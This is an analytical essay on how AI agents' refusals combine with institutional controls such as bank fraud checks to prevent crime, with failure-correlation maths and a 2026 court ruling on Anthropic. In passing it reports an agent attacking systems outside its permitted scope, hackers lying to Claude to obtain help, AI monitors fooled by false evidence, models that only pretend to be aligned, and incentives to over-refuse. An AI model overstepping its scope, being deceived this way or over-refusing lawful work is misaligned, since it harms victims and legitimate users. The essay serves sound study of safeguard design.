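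The Washington court ruled two to one for the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute required malice too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

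The two courts also read some of the evidence differently. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department before it acted that the company did not object to the use in question.

The Washington ruling matters for refusal by agents as well as for contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The evidence included an earlier case in which Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions. On this reasoning, the department might exclude a law-following agent because the agent could mistakenly refuse a lawful order.

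In principle, an agent that refused only unlawful uses would satisfy a contract for all lawful uses. But the department would probably want the final say on which uses were unlawful. A developer would be in a much stronger position if Congress had made the refusals a condition of the department's funding, because officials could hardly call a product a risk for meeting that condition.

Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that companies would stop adding safeguards if they could be excluded for any safeguard the department disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would count as a risk for refusing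 to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

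The court had not announced a decision by 20 November 2026. The department could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the Supply Chain Security Act, while Lin's injunction blocked the broader measures. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to accept the two restrictions, because Lin's ruling leaves it free to buy from a company that does not ask for them.

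## Do refusal and institutional controls fail independently?

Refusal and institutional controls each let some crimes through, so the benefit of having both depends on how often they let through the same ones. Two safeguards fail independently if knowing that one has failed doesn't help anyone predict whether the other has. Let *p* be the probability that refusal fails to stop an attempted crime, and *q* the probability that institutional controls fail to stop it. If either safeguard is enough to prevent the crime and the two fail independently, then

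P(both fail) = *pq*.

If the failures are not independent, the formula needs another term:

P(both fail) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *r* is the correlation between the failures. It is zero if they are independent, positive if they tend to happen on the same crimes, and negative if they tend to happen on different ones.

Suppose refusal fails 20 per cent of the time and institutions fail 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, 6 per cent of attempted crimes get past both. If the correlation between the failures, *r*, is 0.5, about 15 per cent do. The figure can't exceed 20 per cent, because refusal alone stops the other 80 per cent. At that limit, *r* is about 0.76 and institutions stop none of the crimes that refusal misses.

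### Skilled and unskilled offenders

Both safeguards can fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose 90 per cent of offenders are unskilled and 10 per cent are skilled, and the two safeguards fail independently within each group.

| Offenders | Share of all offenders | Refusal fails | Institutions fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 90% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Skilled | 10% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
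| All | 100% | 13.5% | 18% | 8.55% |

The two safeguards fail together 8.55 per cent of the time. That is about three and a half times the 2.43 per cent expected from multiplying their average failure rates, 13.5 per cent and 18 per cent.

The averages are misleading because refusal stops mostly unskilled offenders. Skilled offenders are a tenth of all offenders but two-thirds of those who get past refusal. Institutional controls would fail against 18 per cent of all offenders, but they fail against 63 per cent of those who get past refusal.

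This affects which improvements are worth paying for. The institutions could reduce their average failure rate from 18 to 13.5 per cent by halving their failures against either unskilled or skilled offenders. Halving failures against the unskilled leaves joint failure at about 8.3 per cent, while halving failures against the skilled cuts it to 4.5 per cent. A test that reported only the average would make the two improvements look equally good.

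The example assumes that people who are good at bypassing an agent's refusals are also good at deceiving institutions. That seems likely for an experienced criminal group, but a talented forger may know nothing about jailbreaks. The less correlated these skills are, the closer the joint failure rate is to 2.43 per cent.

### Evidence from software engineering

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and letting the results compete in a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is

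mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the average failure rates gives the (mean of θ)² term but omits the variance of θ. This variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if they are all equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails 40 per cent of the time under one set of conditions and 60 per cent under another. If somebody picks the conditions at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

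That small difference can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it would take 17 programs to do as well.

In crime prevention, the offender takes the place of the input. With two different safeguards, the extra term is a covariance, which is large if the offenders who often defeat one safeguard also often defeat the other. In the example of skilled and unskilled offenders, the covariance is 6.12 percentage points, the difference between 8.55 and 2.43 per cent.

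In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether real programs behave this way. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

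Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities were involved, so shared teaching can't fully explain the result.

Some of the students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle the points form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot about 180 degrees. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever it made the second program fail, the first failed too.

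Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they had warned that the result came from one problem and might not apply to others, and they had not claimed that the voting method never works.

The result applies even less directly to crime, because an AI developer and a bank's fraud department have much less in common than two students with the same assignment. The experiment is good evidence that people who work separately can leave the same gaps, but we can't use it to estimate *r* for refusal and institutional controls.

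Criminals also choose their targets and methods, whereas Knight and Leveson generated test cases at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because even if an attacker knows exactly what he is doing, the defender is uncertain about who will attack, when and how. They conclude that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. But they add that several programs together were much more reliable on average than one alone, so correlated safeguards can still be worth having.

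### What can defeat several safeguards at once?

In a common-cause failure, one shared weakness or event makes two or more safeguards fail together. Let *c* be the probability that such a cause is present in an attempted crime. If the safeguards otherwise fail independently, with probabilities *p* and *q*, then

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*pq*.

However good the two safeguards are, they cannot bring joint failure below *c*.

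The AI company itself may be a shared cause of failure. The same company often trains the agent to refuse, checks customers' identities, monitors their use and keeps the logs. It may also use one written policy to decide what the agent should refuse and what its investigators should look for. Suppose that 2 per cent of attempted crimes are of a kind the policy overlooks, so that refusal and monitoring both miss them, and that each independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. About 2.2 per cent of attempted crimes then get past both. Making each control ten times as reliable against the crimes the policy covers lowers that figure only to 2.0 per cent.

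A company's incentives can also weaken all its safeguards at once. xAI was slow to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and a second safeguard run by xAI would have depended on the same reluctant managers.

Open weights are another shared cause of failure, because an offender who runs a modified model at home escapes both refusal and all the supplier's checks. If 15 per cent of offenders do this, refusal and those checks together can stop at most 85 per cent.

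A false story can deceive both an agent and the person who reviews its work. The GTG-1002 hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms, and an investigator who relied only on the conversation would have read the same lie. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that false evidence deceived only the AI monitors that read it, while monitors that checked independent records could still catch the fraud. An investigator who calls the supposed client therefore adds much more protection than one who rereads the conversation.

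Finally, a government can disable refusal and institutional controls together. It can buy an agent that obeys every order, then dismiss the inspectors who would have objected. O'Keefe and colleagues include "multiple independent veto points" among the usual legal safeguards against official lawbreaking. An inspector the president can dismiss is not an independent veto point, but a court or legislature he doesn't control may be.

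### Which safeguards share few weaknesses?

Refusal and a bank's fraud controls share relatively little. The developer and the bank have different staff and regulators. The agent sees what its user asks for, while the bank sees payments and complaints. The fake bicycle shop's owners might get an agent's help by not mentioning that they have no bicycles, but their customers can still complain to the bank.

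The two safeguards are still not fully independent, because an experienced group will probably be better at defeating both. It may also use a permissive agent to prepare its bank applications. If the bank screens payments with a language model, it may miss some of the same crimes that the AI developer misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models from different companies agreed in most of the cases where both were wrong. Failures of refusal and of bank controls are therefore probably positively correlated, but less strongly than failures of refusal and of monitoring by the same AI company.

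In principle, two safeguards can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs written by deliberately different methods. They showed that using different methods makes joint failure less likely, and that the programs' failures can be negatively correlated.

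Suppose that half of all attempted crimes are threats whose victims pay in cryptocurrency. Refusal misses 10 per cent of these, and banks miss 90 per cent. The other half are fake shops that offenders set up through innocent-looking requests, and for these the rates are reversed. Only 9 per cent of crimes get past both safeguards (10 per cent of 90 per cent for each type), whereas multiplying their average failure rates of 50 per cent would give 25 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini call this sort of design "tailored diversity", in which each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

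A less reliable control can therefore be more useful than a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with refusal's. Suppose that refusal fails 20 per cent of the time and a government can pay for one more safeguard. With a control that fails 10 per cent of the time, but whose failures have a correlation of 0.6 with refusal's, both safeguards fail 9.2 per cent of the time. With an independent control that fails 30 per cent of the time, both fail 6 per cent of the time.

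*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment research. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a system that only pretends to be aligned during training.

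Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI system's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker model. These three techniques are easy to add to current training methods, but they turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. All three may fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

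Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in AI debate and representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers identify and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only weakness the two clearly share is the risk that training will generalise badly. Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways.

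Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It concerns AI systems that cause catastrophes, not criminal customers, and deliberately leaves out monitoring and governance. It still bears on refusal, because developers use some of these techniques to teach models to refuse. A developer may gain less from adding another of the usual training methods than from letting an outside body check for the same crime.

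### Does trusted access weaken both safeguards?

If either of two safeguards can stop a crime on its own, adding the second normally doesn't let through anything the first would have stopped. Trusted access is an exception, because customers who pass the identity check get fewer refusals.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a customer's status can change what a model will do. GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited a published security flaw for an ordinary customer, but wrote it for a verified defender. Even for the defender, it would not run the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to more thoroughly vetted customers, built a tool to do so and tried it on a test system. A criminal with a good enough false identity might therefore get this help without a jailbreak.

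Suppose that a criminal has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the ordinary refusals and an 80 per cent chance of getting help once the company has relaxed them. He has a 10 per cent chance of passing the identity check with false papers, and can still try the ordinary model if he fails. His overall chance of getting help is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5 per cent.

Without trusted access, the criminal's chance of success would be 5 per cent. If the company instead checked everybody and kept its refusals strict, he would have to defeat both safeguards, and his chance would be 0.5 per cent. But honest security testers still could not get the help they need.

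Whether trusted access makes crime easier thus depends on what the company would otherwise do. In this example, it is more dangerous than refusing everyone's risky requests, but much safer than relaxing refusals for everyone, which would give the criminal an 80 per cent chance. The extra risk over strict refusals may still be worthwhile if defenders use the model to fix enough security flaws.

OpenAI also keeps some safeguards in place after verification. In its May 2026 description of the programme, it said it would still block verified defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems. It also monitors for misuse. If monitoring stopped half of the falsely verified criminals before they got useful help, the overall chance in the example would fall from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent.

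Stronger account security addresses a different danger, the theft of an honest member's account. OpenAI now lists hardware security keys, small devices used to sign in, among the things that individual members should check when they have trouble with access. A key makes such theft harder, but it does not stop someone who lied when he joined, or professionals such as Goldberg and Martin, whose real names and jobs might have passed the check.

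Requiring a network's owner to confirm each test would make the safeguards more independent, because a criminal with a false identity would still have to deceive the owner, who would have different evidence. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems customers are targeting and whether those customers have permission.

### What would it take to measure joint failure?

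Nobody seems to have measured how often refusal and an institutional control fail against the same offenders. The closest studies examine several technical safeguards on AI systems. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that estimates based on testing each safeguard alone understated how many attacks got past the combination. *Evaluate the Stack* describes a study in which failures were positively correlated for all 15 measurable pairs of safeguards, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of the association disappeared when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

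These results make a correlation of 0.5 plausible for two safeguards on the same AI system. They are weak evidence about refusal and a bank's controls, because the AI system and the bank have different information. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes in its second update that layering flawed safeguards can give much stronger protection. It adds that AI changes so quickly that researchers struggle to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work.

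Ordinary company records can't fill this gap. An AI company knows which requests its agent refused, and a bank knows which payments it blocked, but they usually can't match their cases. Even if they could, nobody would learn whether the bank would have stopped a fraud that the agent's refusal had already ended. Police files have the opposite bias, because they mostly contain crimes that got past at least some of the safeguards.

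A government testing body could get better evidence from an experiment in which volunteers with different levels of skill attempt a harmless version of the same fraud. Each volunteer would try to get help from an agent and then try to get a payment past a simulated bank. If the agent refused, the testers would supply the missing material so that the volunteer could still attempt the bank stage. The testers would also need to record each volunteer's skill, the type of fraud, the model and any false story the volunteer used.

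Only four counts are necessary to calculate *p*, *q* and *r*. With 1,000 attempts and the failure rates in the example of skilled and unskilled offenders, the testers should find roughly these numbers:

| | Bank fails | Bank succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails | 86 | 49 |
| Refusal succeeds | 94 | 771 |

If the failures were independent, the testers would expect about 24 joint failures instead of 86, so an experiment of this size could easily detect the difference. They should then repeat the calculation separately for skilled and unskilled volunteers. If the correlation disappeared within each group, skill would explain it, and the best remedy would be a control that skilled offenders find hard to defeat. If it remained, the testers should look for another shared cause, such as a false story that worked on both the agent and the bank.

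The experiment would have to include different kinds of crime, since the correlation may be very different for a fake shop than for extortion. Volunteers would have less to gain than real criminals and might give up sooner, so the testers would probably underestimate how often each safeguard fails.

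## How do offenders, companies and lawmakers respond when one control is added to the other?

Two controls are complements if each makes the other more useful, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. If refusal alone stops 80 per cent of attempted crimes and institutional controls alone stop 70 per cent, the two together stop 94 per cent when they fail independently. Institutions then add only 14 percentage points, compared with 70 if agents refused nothing, so the two are substitutes as long as nobody changes their behaviour. They can become complements if people respond to them, or if one control provides information that the other lacks.

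### Do offenders go elsewhere?

Sceptics of refusal expect a criminal to switch to another agent. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have looked for it after many efforts to prevent physical crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations of what happened to crime outside a measure's target, 26 per cent showed displacement and 27 per cent showed the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell where nobody had tried to prevent it. In the thirteen studies that allowed the sizes of the effects to be compared, when crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the target.

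These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred. The review also left out measures that relied mainly on targeted policing. Drug dealing may move more readily than other crimes, since *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) notes that four studies of crackdowns on drug trafficking found displacement.

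Displacement is likely to be greater among people who use AI agents. An extortionist can open an account with a different company in minutes, whereas a burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn when its residents are out. One person can also publish a model without refusals for everyone to use. Researchers have mostly studied movement from place to place. For AI, they would need to know how often offenders switch tools, which is harder to observe because the new tool may be on a private computer.

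Evidence from cybercrime supports some of these fears. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes the seizure of fifteen domains belonging to booters, services that sell attacks on websites. One booter had already registered a spare domain, which was among the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure. APNIC concluded that seizing the domains did not help victims, although other researchers have measured temporary falls in attacks after such seizures.

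Some customers never follow a booter to its new address. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), by researchers who studied a later operation, argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals would be a success in itself. Refusal may have a similar effect if it discourages opportunists. Some benefit could even diffuse to other companies, because an offender who hears that one AI company reports extortionists may not know which others do, and may avoid them all. Nobody seems to have measured this.

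Because of displacement, in which offenders blocked by one control switch to another route, two controls can prevent more crime together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose 100 groups are each planning one extortion. Eighty would use an agent that a company hosts, and 20 would run an open model on a rented computer. If only the hosted agents refuse, and half of the 80 groups switch to rented computers, refusal prevents 40 crimes. If only the cloud companies' checks stop offenders from renting computers, and half of the 20 groups switch to hosted agents, the checks prevent 10. Using both controls prevents all 100 crimes, twice the sum of their separate effects.

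Real controls would leave gaps, and some groups would run a model on their own computers. But the example suggests that if a country's AI companies already build agents to refuse criminal requests, its government should look next at the alternatives available to offenders.

### Will companies do only what the law rewards?

A company may respond to a new control by neglecting an old one. Suppose the sales-agent company spends $20,000 a year testing whether its agent refuses to help with fraud, because the testing reduces the damages it expects to pay by $30,000. Lawmakers then create a safe harbour, a rule that in this case protects a company from lawsuits as long as it verifies its customers, which costs $10,000. The company starts verifying customers and stops testing refusals, since it no longer expects to pay damages. If the tests prevented more fraud than the identity checks do, the safe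 harbour has made victims worse off.

Lawmakers could avoid this by making the protection depend on both precautions. They could also limit it to crimes that an identity check might have stopped, so the company would still be liable if a customer with a genuine passport got help with an obvious fraud.

Penalties can cause the opposite problem. If a company pays whenever its agent helps a criminal but never pays for turning away an honest customer, its cheapest option may be to make the agent refuse anything that looks risky. A duty to report suspicious users could have a similar effect, which economists have studied in banking.

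### When more reports carry less information

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

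Let β be the probability that a transaction is criminal given the bank's signal, *I* the probability that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. Once it has monitored the transaction, the bank reports it when

β × *I* × *F* > *c*.

In Takáts's model, a bank has no reason to monitor transactions if the fine is very low, and it reports only suspicious ones if the fine is moderate. If the fine is very high, the bank reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the reports and prosecutes no more launderers than it would with no fine. Society is worse off than with no fine because the bank has also paid for useless monitoring and paperwork.

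The same calculation applies to an AI company. Suppose it has 100,000 accounts, of which criminals hold 1,000, and its classifier correctly identifies 90 per cent of criminals and 90 per cent of honest users. The classifier flags 10,800 accounts, of which 900 belong to criminals. A flagged account has about an 8.3 per cent chance of belonging to a criminal, and an unflagged one about 0.11 per cent. Assume that a report costs $50 in staff time and that the police would uncover 10 per cent of unreported criminals. The company then reports flagged accounts if the fine exceeds $6,000, and every account if it exceeds about $446,000.

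One in 12 reported users is a criminal when the fine is between those amounts, but only one in 100 is when the fine is higher. At the higher fine, the police would do just as well by picking accounts at random, and they would receive the names of 99,000 honest people instead of 9,900.

Automation makes this worse. If software cuts the cost of a report to 50 cents, the company reports everybody once the fine exceeds about $4,460. An agent that automatically reported each refusal to the police could therefore flood them, even under a fairly small fine.

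American banking records are consistent with the model. Fines rose steeply from the late 1990s, and banks' reports of suspicious activity rose with them. Between 2001 and 2004, annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 44,500 a year, more than twice the rate from 1997 to 2000. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered barely changed.

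Prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, and pressure on companies to report doesn't always produce worthless reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Report quality probably depends on whether inspectors examine how a company makes its decisions or only punish it for the cases it missed.

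Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the AI example, a fee of $49.50 would cancel the effect of automation. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that they discouraged careless reports without adding to the industry's costs. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government would investigate those crimes harder, which already makes an unreported case riskier for the bank.

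His model assumes that a bank cannot convey how suspicious it is of a transaction. An AI company could attach a risk score and the relevant messages to each report, so the police could start with the worst cases. A regulator could later compare the score with the company's records to check whether the company had scored honestly. This would make excessive reporting less harmful, but each mistaken report would expose more of an innocent person's conversations.

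### Should lawmakers combine rules and lawsuits?

Economists once tended to treat safety rules and lawsuits as alternatives. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper published in 1990, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen showed why a government might want both. Shavell had argued for regulation because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Kolstad and colleagues set those problems aside and considered a company that doesn't know how much care a court will demand.

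Under the law of negligence, the company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Let *C*(*x*) be the cost of taking *x* precautions, *A*(*x*) the expected harm, and *R*(*x*) the probability that the court will demand more than *x*. The company minimises

*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*),

whereas society would want it to minimise *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*).

Suppose each precaution costs the sales-agent company $30,000 a year, and a court is equally likely to demand any number of precautions from one to five. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

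| Precautions | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to company, lawsuits alone | Cost to company, with a legal minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 150 | 126 | Not allowed |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 96 | 105 |
| 3 | 20 | 110 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 124 | 121 | 121 |

In a hypothetical case, three precautions are best for society, but a company that worries only about lawsuits takes two. If the law then requires at least two, the company takes three, even though it already met the requirement. The legal minimum rules out the possibility that a court will accept one precaution, so two now seem less likely to be enough. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who use both liability and a legal minimum should generally set the minimum below the level of care they actually want.

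Combining the two controls does not always help. A company that is only slightly unsure what a court will demand may already take too much care, because a little extra care makes it much less likely to lose a lawsuit. A legal minimum would then add to the excess. Kolstad and colleagues recommend using both controls when companies are very uncertain, when they expect courts to be too lenient, or when further precautions are expensive. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treated the result as a conjecture that still needed completing.

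The reasoning applies best to companies that victims can find and sue. Courts have little experience with agents, so a deployer can hardly know how well its agent must refuse to commit fraud. A modest legal minimum, such as a duty to test whether the agent refuses plainly criminal orders, could supplement liability without specifying everything a careful company should do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might treat the use of an agent not designed to follow the law as negligence in itself. That would remove some uncertainty, but a company could respond by making its agent refuse too much.

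The model is much less informative about Kendall's extortionists. It concerns accidents, and the company in it doesn't face an opponent who looks for a supplier with weaker precautions. It also assumes that regulators enforce the minimum perfectly, which no test of an agent's refusals can ensure. It doesn't cover a choice between refusal and identity checks, since both operate before the harm.

### Designs in which each control supplies what the other lacks

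Verified credentials and agent-level refusal are complements, because a credential can give an agent a fact it needs to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its network. The hospital signs a credential that names the tester, lists the systems he may attack and expires on Friday. The tester's agent checks the signature, compares each target with the list, and refuses to attack anything else. Without the credential, an agent that refuses illegal orders could only guess whether the hospital had agreed to the test, and the credential would do little to restrain an agent that obeyed every order.

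The agent would still need a trustworthy way to confirm that the signature belongs to the hospital, perhaps through a public registry. It should also refuse to lock the hospital's files for ransom, even if every target is on the list. Because GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its permitted scope in AISI's test, separate software should check the same list and block any connection the agent attempts to a system that isn't on it.

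The agent's operator should keep only proof that the check succeeded, so that thieves cannot steal a list of targets. An honest tester whose credential has just expired may look like an intruder, so a missing credential should be a reason to refuse the task but not to ban him or report him to the police.

Another design uses refusals as evidence. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a fraudster who can try 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting help. Closing his account after three refusals cuts that to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The refusals also give investigators an early warning, and if he opens another account, the record of his earlier wording may help the company recognise him.

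Rules that close accounts after repeated refusals put honest users at considerable risk. If an agent wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 300 requests a novelist makes in a year, she should expect three mistaken refusals, and a rule that closed accounts after three in a year would probably shut her out. A better rule would count only closely related refusals within a few days, and have a person read them before the company acted. The company should delete records of isolated refusals soon afterwards, because a permanent list would include people's questions about drugs, abuse and their own past crimes. If someone inside a company gives the illegal order, the record should go to an auditor whom that person can't dismiss.

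O'Keefe and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which the government's AI agents would refuse to deal with other agents unless those agents could be shown to follow the law. An agent's identifier could include a certificate that it had reached a minimum score in tests of obedience to the law. A company that wanted to sell to the government through an agent would then have a commercial reason to choose one that refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had induced them to sign, which could give businesses a similar reason to avoid such agents in private deals.

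This addresses one of the main weaknesses of refusal, which is that a principal gains nothing by choosing an agent that may disobey him. But the certificate is only as reliable as the test, and it must become invalid if somebody retrains the model. Banks and data brokers could demand certificates too, but this, like agent identifiers, would not stop Kendall's extortionists from emailing him.

Certification doesn't have to reveal who owns an agent, because the certificate describes the agent's conduct in a test. However, if each check went through a central registry, the registry could record every business the agent dealt with. A certificate that those businesses could verify themselves would avoid this. Some law-abiding agents would also fail the test or come from developers who couldn't afford it. The owners of these agents would lose business despite doing nothing wrong, so they would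 need a cheap way to appeal and retake the test.
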